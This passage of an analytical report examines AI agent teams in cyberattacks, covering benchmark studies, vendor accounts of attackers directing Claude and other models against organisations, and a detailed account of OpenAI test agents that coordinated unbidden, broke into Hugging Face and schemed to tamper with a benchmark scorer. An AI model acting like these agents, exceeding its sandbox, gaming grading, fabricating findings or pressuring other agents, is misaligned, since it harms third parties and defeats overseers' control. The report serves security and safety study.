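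Speed depended even more on ordinary engineering. CTFSOLVER averaged 141 seconds on the easy tasks it solved, the fastest of all 15 systems. VulnBot took almost an hour, in part because it opened a new remote connection for each command and waited up to two minutes whenever a tool paused for input. Peng and colleagues attribute newmapta's even slower times to the general-purpose agent software it runs on. The averages cover only solved tasks, which makes weak systems such as Cruiser look better than they are, since Cruiser solved only a few medium-level tasks but solved those quickly.

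### Paying for parallel attempts

Running several agents in parallel can raise the chance that at least one succeeds, even if they don't cooperate. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 30% chance per attempt, four attempts raise the chance to 76%, but they can cost up to four times as much as one. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. Eleven challenges in the previous comparison remained unsolved after all 270 GPT-5 runs, so running more copies would probably have helped little on those.

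Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, tried to avoid this problem by running the same model in different scaffolds. Seven of the eight researchers work at Alias Robotics, a security company, and all the agents used its alias2-mini model. They tested the agents on 33 challenges from Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag tasks.

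The two best scaffolds, adapted from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, solved 15 challenges each. When four scaffolds raced on every challenge without communicating, they solved 17, the same number they had solved between them in separate runs. The race took 24 hours, compared with 91.5 hours for running them one after another. When the researchers let the agents exchange findings through a shared file, or blackboard, the total rose to 19.

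The blackboard team found four more flags than the Codex scaffold, which solved 15 challenges, but it cost more than three times as much ($5,480 against $1,713) and took slightly longer (20.2 hours against 18.4). The researchers compare the team's cost with that of the Claude scaffold, which also solved 15 challenges but cost $5,122, and this makes the improvement look almost free. A fairer comparison would give Codex about three attempts at each challenge for the same money.

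It is also unclear how much the shared file contributed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five challenges that agents solved with the blackboard but not in the silent race, and three of those solutions came from an agent that neither read the file nor wrote to it. The list doesn't match the reported total, which rose by two, although five gains and one loss should have raised it by four. Chance can account for some of the change, because two results had already flipped between the separate runs and the race, and agents could not communicate in either. The researchers write that an initial look at other coordination methods found the effect "largely nominal on a single-model team".

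Unequal computing budgets confound any comparison between a team of agents and a single agent. The AI Security Institute ran seven models through simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system. Its paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, reports that performance rose log-linearly with the computing used during the attack, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same amount of progress and no sign of levelling off. A team that uses ten times as many tokens as a single agent should therefore get further even if its division of labor contributes nothing.

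*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that used parallel sub-agents, holding cost equal. The agent with sub-agents did not lead until it had spent about four times the single agent's average cost. On one of the two benchmarks, where the agent had only a written specification to build from, the single agent led at almost every budget. On 10 of 30 tasks, sub-agents switched between helping and hurting when the researchers repeated the comparison, which is a reason for caution about security tests that run each task once or twice. Coding is different from breaking into systems, but the same cost comparison applies to both.

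### Stronger models

The advantage of a carefully designed team seems to shrink as models improve. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, tested five systems on the 104 XBOW challenges. With GPT-4o, the systems solved between 27% and 39% of the challenges, so the best solved 44% more than the weakest. With GPT-5, they solved between 40% and 49%, and that gap fell to 22.5%. The researchers conclude that separate roles mostly compensated for models that followed instructions poorly, and that newer models can handle a complicated job without having it broken up.

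The paper's own figures are slightly more favorable to teams than this conclusion. The three multi-agent systems averaged about 36% with GPT-4o, against 28% for the other two. With GPT-5 the lead narrowed but remained, at about 46% against 41%. The lead can't be attributed to the division of roles alone, because the systems also differ in their tools and reference material.

A stronger model also made up for differences in system design on a task that required combining two weaknesses. Only five of the 30 DeepSeek runs that Peng and colleagues examined completed the task. LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark succeeded once each, which the researchers attribute to the systems' explicit records of earlier findings. CTFSOLVER also succeeded once, which they attribute to coincidence. The other two successes came from the two coding-agent baselines. When the researchers gave three single-agent systems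 a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, all three completed the task reliably.

Some problems remain even with better models. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 58% of the failures to planning and memory. Agents forgot passwords they had found, committed too early to a bad route, or kept gathering information without using it. Better tools did not fix these failures. The researchers reduced their share to 27%, without changing the number of agents, by having the agent estimate how hard each route was and abandon the unpromising ones.

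Newer models have since overtaken those in all these security comparisons. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier trends in cyber ability. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's 32-step corporate attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a narrower AISI test suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. These results compare models, so they do not show what a second agent would have added, but they leave less room for a team to improve on a single agent in the older tests.

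The nearest evidence on recent models comes from research on general agent tasks. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Luna on four benchmarks. On two of them, command-line tasks and building software from a specification, standard multi-agent methods did consistently worse than a single agent. The paper attributes this to splitting up chains of steps in which each step depended on the last. A method called SAIGE avoided this loss and scored best on the other two benchmarks, one of which covers research tasks.

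An intrusion involves both parallel and sequential work. Several agents could examine different parts of Marlow's network at the same time, but each step on the route from the booking office to the customer server depends on the one before. A team should therefore help most with surveying a large network and least with following a single route through it. Most of the comparisons above used web challenges with one small site each, where there is little to survey.

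## Attackers who directed teams of agents, 2025 and 2026

Records of real attacks show how attackers organized their agents, which decisions people kept for themselves and where the agents failed. They cannot establish whether a team of agents does better than one, because attackers do not run controlled comparisons. The earliest well-documented case appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the attackers in mid-September 2025 and calls them GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people who abuse AI.

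### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers divided the work into three levels. At the top, human operators chose each target and entered it into the system. Below them, an orchestration layer split the attack into technical tasks, tracked progress, moved from one stage to the next and combined results from many sessions. At the bottom, Claude sub-agents carried out the tasks, which included scanning for weaknesses, checking stolen passwords, moving between machines and extracting data.

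Anthropic describes the middle level in two ways. In one passage Claude itself is the orchestrator, and in another it is an "execution engine" inside a larger system that itself tracked the state of the attack. Both descriptions could be accurate if an ordinary program tracked the state and called a Claude instance to do the planning. A planning instance would have needed a view of the whole attack, whereas a program could have handed out tasks without any instance having that view.

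The system combined copies with a division of tasks. It attacked several organizations at once and kept a separate context for each, so Marlow Freight would have been one of about 30 parallel jobs. Within each job, sub-agents received different tasks. Anthropic does not say whether they also had different instructions and tools, as the specialists in HPTSA did, or were identical instances given different tasks.

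People approved three kinds of step: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take and keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the combined time was at most about 14% in both examples.

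Those proportions agree with the campaign's best-known figure, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic estimated this figure from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, and does not define the unit of work. "Tactical" also excludes strategy and presumably the labor of building the system. Still, the AI clearly worked with less human direction than in a case Anthropic identified in June 2025, in which an attacker used Claude during intrusions but directed the operations closely throughout.

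Claude had the most autonomy in the stage that included exfiltration, which the research systems mostly leave out. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value, and a person reviewed the results only before the final transfer. Claude also kept notes on each campaign in files, which let operators resume work after days away. Anthropic has evidence that the group gave other teams its access to some networks, and those teams would have needed such notes too.

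The Claude agents often overstated their findings and occasionally made up data. They reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, without the known answers that a capture-the-flag exercise provides. Anthropic calls the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but does not estimate how much time the attackers lost.

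The operators posed as security staff doing authorized tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own, which makes such an attack hard to detect for a monitor that sees only one context. According to Anthropic, it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. It has not said how long the attackers worked before they were first detected, so it is unclear whether dividing the tasks delayed detection, or by how much.

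Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, largely because they could not check it. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so its knowledge of the victims' networks came mainly from Claude's inputs and outputs, and it knew that Claude had invented some results.

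The speed of the operation is the best answer to these doubts in Anthropic's evidence. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second, faster than any person could type them. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, as one would expect if Claude was sifting stolen files instead of explaining things to a reader. Both observations are strong evidence of automation, but they don't show how good the agents' decisions were, because a crude script can also send several requests a second.

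### Orchestration among 832 banned accounts

A later study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, matched each account's actions to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

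GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-scoring accounts used more than 30. Across the sample, the number of techniques and the risk score had a correlation of 0.27, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration, chaining the stages of an attack together and letting an agent decide what to do next.

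The study shows convincingly that a count of techniques is a poor guide to danger. Its evidence linking orchestration to higher risk is one striking case. The risk score includes a judgment of how much the model contributed, so an attack that ran mostly on AI would rank high almost automatically. ATT&CK also had no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it in the other 831 accounts and check whether it was associated with higher risk there too.

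Most of the accounts used Claude for more ordinary work than directing a team of agents. Two thirds (560) used it to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the percentages don't describe attackers in general.

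### Anthropic's cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that attackers of every class it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and warns that they are not typical.

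GTG-10007 resembles the 2025 campaign most closely. Its operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They routinely ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms", in which a lead agent split reconnaissance and post-intrusion work into tasks and sent them to many sub-agents at once. The group had five lines of work, including intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments and research into unknown flaws in security products. Target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions carried over from one session to the next.

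The same group ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect material from websites, including those of the US military and government. These agents look like copies, since they all had the same job of finding and downloading content. They needed no supervision, but gathering public material is much easier than breaking into a network. The human operators spent most of their time developing the system and reading its output. They stepped in once it had gained access to a network, and Anthropic found that they did this only for victims inside China, although the automated part of the operation targeted organizations worldwide.

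The clearest case of agents with different jobs is that of GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Some sub-agents explored a site from outside, some explored it after login, some reviewed code, and some vetted findings from different AI models. This last group acted as validators, which suggests that the activist had run into invented results, as GTG-1002 had. The agents took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions.

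GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, used specialist agents and copies at different times. For one kind of attack, a person defined the scope for each target, and the system assigned parallel agents to reconnaissance and exploitation. It then retested their findings before adding them to a report. Later, the operation found a working route into an AI company and repeated it with small changes against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It sought access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

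Another group of attackers, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective, gave their agents broad goals and left the details to them. The operators often did not understand the networks they were attacking. One operator broke into a software provider and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic does not describe a division of roles among those agents, so the case provides little evidence of teamwork among them, although it does show attackers delegating work to AI.

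GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used separate automated workflows to prepare infrastructure, send deceptive emails and extract data, but a person made each decision about whom to target. Some of its thefts from cloud storage ran on a timer. The data it stole included more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic's evidence agrees with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, which researchers associate with Russian intelligence.

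Anthropic found that several of the most serious compromises in its cases came from operations where a person directed every step. Autonomy made attacks cheaper and let one operator handle more victims, but the damage depended on who the victims were and what they had stored.

### Files from the attackers' own servers

Anthropic's cases rely on its own records of what people asked Claude to do. Four other investigations started from the attackers' files. These files may contain role definitions, target lists and logs, and they can show the work of several companies' models together. A role defined in a configuration file shows only what the attacker planned, so a log is needed to confirm that an agent filled it.

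The largest team on record had 44 agents. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) describes three server environments that different attackers had used against Japanese organizations. ARTEX is an autonomous penetration-testing system that other investigators had linked to recent data thefts. In the first environment, the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing tool. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) explains that the platform divided the work among the 44 agents, from reconnaissance through exfiltration to report writing.

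An open-source system of the same name ran as a single agent in the tests by Peng and colleagues, so the attacker may have had a newer version or a different configuration. The number 44 should still count only as a description of the design until someone can confirm from logs how many agents did useful work. The files do establish that the process was structured. According to The Hacker News, each target had a report in the same format with an index of evidence, which an operator working by hand would be unlikely to produce.

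The other two environments belonged to attackers who used AI far less. One personally led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and tool building. The other was an experienced operator who used AI only to help write tools. Trend Micro emphasizes that the involvement of AI varied widely and that attackers still got in through outdated and misconfigured systems.

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from November 2026, is more informative about failure than the others. A lone operator in Taiwan built a group of 12 agents and used them to target hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Each agent had its own role, though some roles overlapped. Some agents built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator breached universities and emergency service providers, and took medical data.

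Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator fell back on weaker models that ran on local hardware and did not refuse. These agents made frequent mistakes and produced more output than one person could handle. The operator had also told them not to bother him or her, and as a result they passed over a Honduran military base that they judged to be out of scope. Acronis presents the case as showing how effective one person with agents can be, but its findings suggest that the agents increased the operator's reach far more than the quality of the attacks.

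Operators of CyberCartel, a criminal group in Latin America that has attacked financial institutions for more than a decade, used models from different companies at different stages of their attacks on banks and payment providers. Straiker's *CARLIY0S*, published in October 2026, is named after the system they used, which combined Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and a model from Kimi. Five "Grok miners" filled a database with stolen account details and passwords. Four roles based on Claude assessed possible attacks and debated targets, and one of them, the arbiter, made the final decision.

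Few of the research systems have agents debate each other, but CARLIY0S does, and it adds an arbiter to end the debate. Straiker writes that the group had "configured" the four roles, so it is safer to treat the debate as part of the design than as a known cause of any breach. Because the group used models from different companies, each company could see only the part of the operation that ran on its own model, and investigators needed the group's own files to put the parts together.

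The fourth case was an attack on government systems in Taiwan. The Israeli company Dream published its research on August 12, 2026, and Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, described the attack as apparently the first fully autonomous AI operation against a government. The system worked in 12 waves over about four days in early July. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight sub-agents ran in parallel in each wave, each with its own target or technique.

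The eight agents Dream describes could therefore be copies in one wave and specialists in the next. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* adds that the agents evaluated each attack and improved later ones. Between waves, the system could collect what the agents had learned before assigning new work. Dream reports that the agents mapped 21 connected systems, the kind of broad survey where parallel agents should help most.

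Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on August 13 without blaming any state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. This independently confirms the break-in, but knowledge of the eight agents comes from the archive that Dream recovered. The evidence linking the campaign to China is also weaker than the headlines suggest. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Dream inferred from the language of the files that the operator used Chinese, but did not connect the campaign to any state or named group.

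### Speed and volume

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a theft that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced to an attacker who was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and used them as a base for a multi-agent framework that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that this time included planning and building the campaign as well as carrying it out.

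Humans carried out the original break-in and gave the agents a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. After that, the system handled technical problems without an operator. The instructions were ready-made playbooks for scanning and harvesting, which suggests that the agents repeated a routine across many targets more than they consulted one another as specialists.

The second case began on September 25, 2026, when someone sent agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over the following weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the agents breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, and that the attacker had nothing more to do after starting them. The attacker paid about $5,000 to use models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or about $50 per breach and $4 per site attacked.

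At that price, attackers can tolerate an 8% success rate, so copies of an agent are enough as long as there are plenty of weakly defended sites to try. TrendAI researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, similarly wrote that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce but that the work was still "looking for unlocked doors".

More attackers appear to be directing teams of agents. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators had found about 1,000 suspect servers since October, and that JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's responses to computer attacks, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most hosted AI tools such as ARTEX. It is hard to tell from the number of servers how many separate attackers there are, or whether any of them used more than one agent.

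### What people still decided

In every one of these operations, one or more people decided to attack and roughly whom to target. Anthropic found that attackers remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money. These decisions depend on the attacker's interests, which an agent cannot easily work out from what it finds on a network. A model can find a customer database, for instance, but whether to sell it, ransom it or keep quiet about it depends on what the attacker wants and what risks they will accept.

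Some attackers did without approvals in the middle of an attack. GTG-1002's operators had reviewed the agents' work before each major step, but in the attack on 1,200 websites the person approved nothing after the start, and in Google's case the theft could continue without an operator. The reason is probably the value of each target. A spy with one chance at a ministry has good reason to check before the agents do something conspicuous, whereas a thief with 1,200 targets loses little if the agents ruin ten of them. The drawback of leaving the agents alone is that the operator can miss important decisions, and in the BOSSAI case the operator never got to decide about the military base.

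A claim that an attack was "fully autonomous" therefore needs to state where the autonomy began and ended. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026, less than a month after Dream's announcement, that Google had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. Both companies' statements can be true, because Google's findings covered the second quarter of the year and the attack in Taiwan took place in July. The companies may also mean different things by the term. The agents Dream described apparently ran from the first scan to the theft of data with minimal oversight, but somebody had built the system and directed it at a government.

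Google found that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used Google's Gemini model to design a system that would handle the early stages of an intrusion by itself. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the group was still trying to build the system. Such failures are seldom made public, so the published cases overrepresent systems that worked.

### Vendors' interests and the strength of the evidence

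Most of the organizations that reported these cases sell AI models or protection against attacks. Their figures also measure different things, and the most eye-catching one, the number of targets, is the weakest measure of what a team of agents achieved.

| Case | Targets | Reported results | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Anthropic | About 30 organizations | A handful of confirmed intrusions | Records of Claude use |
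| GTG-10007, Anthropic | About 50 organizations | Access to an education company and a retailer; citizen records from a government agency | Records of Claude use |
| GTG-50029, Anthropic | 42 organizations | Access to at least 14 | Records of Claude use |
| 44 agents in Japan, The Hacker News | At least 19 organizations | Tests of weaknesses, with a report on each | Exposed server |
| BOSSAI, Acronis | Hundreds of organizations | Breaches at universities and emergency services providers | Operator's infrastructure |
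| CARLIY0S, Straiker | More than 400 financial institutions | Database of 4,493 stolen records | Group's own systems |
| Taiwan, SecureWorld | 21 government systems mapped | 85 employee accounts; more than 2,500 personnel records | Archive of about 1,400 files |
| Website attacks, Forlini | More than 1,200 websites | About 100 companies breached | Security researchers, through Reuters |

Security companies benefit when customers believe that attacks have fundamentally changed. Straiker, which sells products that test and guard AI agents, tells security teams in the opening summary of its CARLIY0S findings to invest in AI-driven testing, detection and response. It also claims that its investigation is the first of its type. TrendAI (2026), the business-security division of Trend Micro, quoted its director of cybercrime research in July as saying that AI had become "a teammate embedded in the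 operation itself". Three months later, TrendAI examined three attackers and found only one whose AI filled anything like that role.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to present its models as powerful and its safety staff as vigilant. It also has a political reason, since Forlini reports that its chief executive has warned of devastating cyberattacks with openly downloadable models, which compete with Anthropic's. In its account of GTG-1002, the company argues that the abilities behind the attack also make Claude essential for defense. But a company does not obviously profit from announcing that spies used its product to steal from governments, and nobody outside Anthropic could have published the same evidence. For the September 2026 cases, Anthropic also released technical indicators for several groups, which give other defenders a way to check parts of its account that they lacked in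 2025.

A company's findings deserve more weight when they go against its own interest. Anthropic admitted that Claude invented results, and that some of the worst compromises in its records needed no autonomy. Trend Micro wrote that the attackers used familiar weaknesses, which customers can fix without buying anything new. Acronis published a long list of failures by the agents it was warning about. These admissions make the general picture, that agents do a great deal of work but do it unevenly, more credible than the superlative claims.

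Each company sees only some of the attacks, which biases even honest reports. Anthropic can investigate only people who use Claude. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers both Gemini and other companies' tools, but only the activity that Google and Mandiant come across. Investigators usually recover an attacker's files because the attacker carelessly left them exposed. A disciplined group that ran its own models on its own machines and protected its servers would be missing from all of these sources, and its agents might be organized quite differently.

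## Attacks by OpenAI's own agents that nobody ordered, 2026

In the criminal and espionage cases, a person always decided to attack. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents found one another and divided the work.

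Outside researchers could study this attack in far more detail than any of the criminal ones. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. OpenAI acknowledged in an accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

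### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a program and one flaw in it, which the agent has to use to capture a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

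Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, the flaw does not let an attacker reach the flag. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had solved. This figure may be lower than the developers' estimate because OpenAI counted some answers as correct that were reached by unintended routes. The 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so the agents that sought help were overwhelmingly the ones that were stuck.

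About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to communicate with others. OpenAI had not given the agents a channel for communication, but some noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service and began leaving messages there.

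### From a request for help to an intrusion

The agents had begun leaving each other messages before the test. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed, and others soon found such notes and added their own. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the shared service. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity took the service down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents had a new message board.

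| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | An agent with an impossible task asks for help on what becomes the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| July 9 | A new agent takes over the work of the one that started the board and begins assigning tasks. |
| July 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shares them. |
| July 11, morning | The same agent extracts confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents turn to the attack. |
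| July 11, afternoon | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 12 | Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stop running at about the same time. Others continue. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the agents out. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the intrusion. |
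| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in more than one part of the network. The agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the July 19 alert, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier.

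When the agents attacked Hugging Face, they could already produce the flag for any task, having worked out how within hours of opening the board. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for the scorer's code, or records of earlier tests, that could show how the scorer worked.

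Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems largely to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using. According to METR, an agent could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flag it already had.

OpenAI puts more weight on simple theft of answers. It describes the agents as looking for solutions online and treats the attack as another case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. METR had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt might also reveal something about the scoring, but METR's reading better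 explains why agents that could already produce their flags went on to attack.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's creator but a much larger budget. The creator sent the new agent a file of its findings and let it take over. In its reasoning, the new agent decided to build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and it became the most important coordinator over the next two days. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. It pursued three ideas for getting past the scorer: swapping the target program for an easier one, tampering with the record of what an agent had done, and interfering with the grading itself.

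This agent was influential but never in charge of the whole group. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on July 9 to around 5% by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to almost half.

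Unlike the orchestrators in the research and criminal systems, the coordinator on OpenAI's board had no built-in authority over the other agents, which were separate runs with their own tasks and could ignore its requests. Its advantages were a large budget, which let it outlast many of the others, and its predecessor's notes.

The agents divided much of the work without assigning it. Excluding shared files, about 5% of the messages that METR could sort by type were explicit coordination, such as claims, plans and vetoes. More than half shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. New agents often read the board, picked an open "lane" of work and started on it.

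Leadership also moved to whichever agents had made the latest discovery. The agent that started the board first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials on July 9. Another agent acted on the suggestion and found some the next day. (METR describes two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.) When that agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server on July 11, a second agent did the same and posted its method. Hundreds of others changed course only after that. An agent called JAN183411 was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. It then became one of the attack's main coordinators, and it and an agent called LILY sorted the others into lanes.

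The earlier coordinator played only a small part in the attack. It asked some agents to check whether Hugging Face's network had any connection to the programs they were supposed to hack. The agents found none, and the coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing the question.

Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and none was designed as a specialist. They differed mainly in their assigned benchmark task and remaining budget. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, which resembled the copies in some criminal operations. Others spent many hours on one part of the joint project because they had read about it or because another agent had asked them to. Their common origin probably made this easier. METR observed that agents seemed to understand extremely terse messages immediately, perhaps because the sender was the same model working on a similar problem.

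### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the group's questions required an experiment that could ruin the experimenter's run. The coordinator therefore assigned a few long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take the risk.

One project aimed to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. Because the agent would no longer be running by then, only the rest of the group could benefit from the result. The agent that proposed the idea on July 9 inspired several others to try it, but withdrew when its own turn came. It estimated that the riskier test it was considering had perhaps a 20% chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5% chance of being useful.

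The coordinator later revived the project, assigned it to a series of new owners and told them to find volunteers. The attempts on July 10 failed. Early the next day, a new recruit with a lot of technical help from other agents sent back only the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This took the group about two days and several agents' runs.

Agents that recruited others could be insistent. One agent promised to run a dangerous test, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, on the grounds that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but METR could not confirm that it ran the test.

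The volunteers often gave up little by helping. Many had almost no budget left, and many believed the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen their flag. But at least one agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining, after others had pressed it. It too believed it had spoiled its own chances, and concluded that its "own utility" was perhaps already close to zero.

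Some volunteers seem to have destroyed their own runs. On July 9, one agent tried to force its environment to restart and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, seven agents stopped within five minutes while a group was trying another risky experiment. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. METR did not have time to establish that the experiment was the cause.

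### Holds, vetoes and duplicated work

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and machines, so they developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. A shared item could have an owner. An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to wait, or VETO to block a proposal.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared from shared storage, and the agent that owned it did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write there. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

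The rules worked less well under time pressure. One agent announced a high-stakes action and went ahead after allowing about 40 seconds for a veto, which was too short for anyone to answer. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared material despite its HOLD. Its reasoning shows something like alarm, and it wondered whether the other agent was careless or malicious.

An agent that had gained access to stolen email credentials once asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The objection was narrow, since the agents were reaching the credentials through a machine they had hacked.

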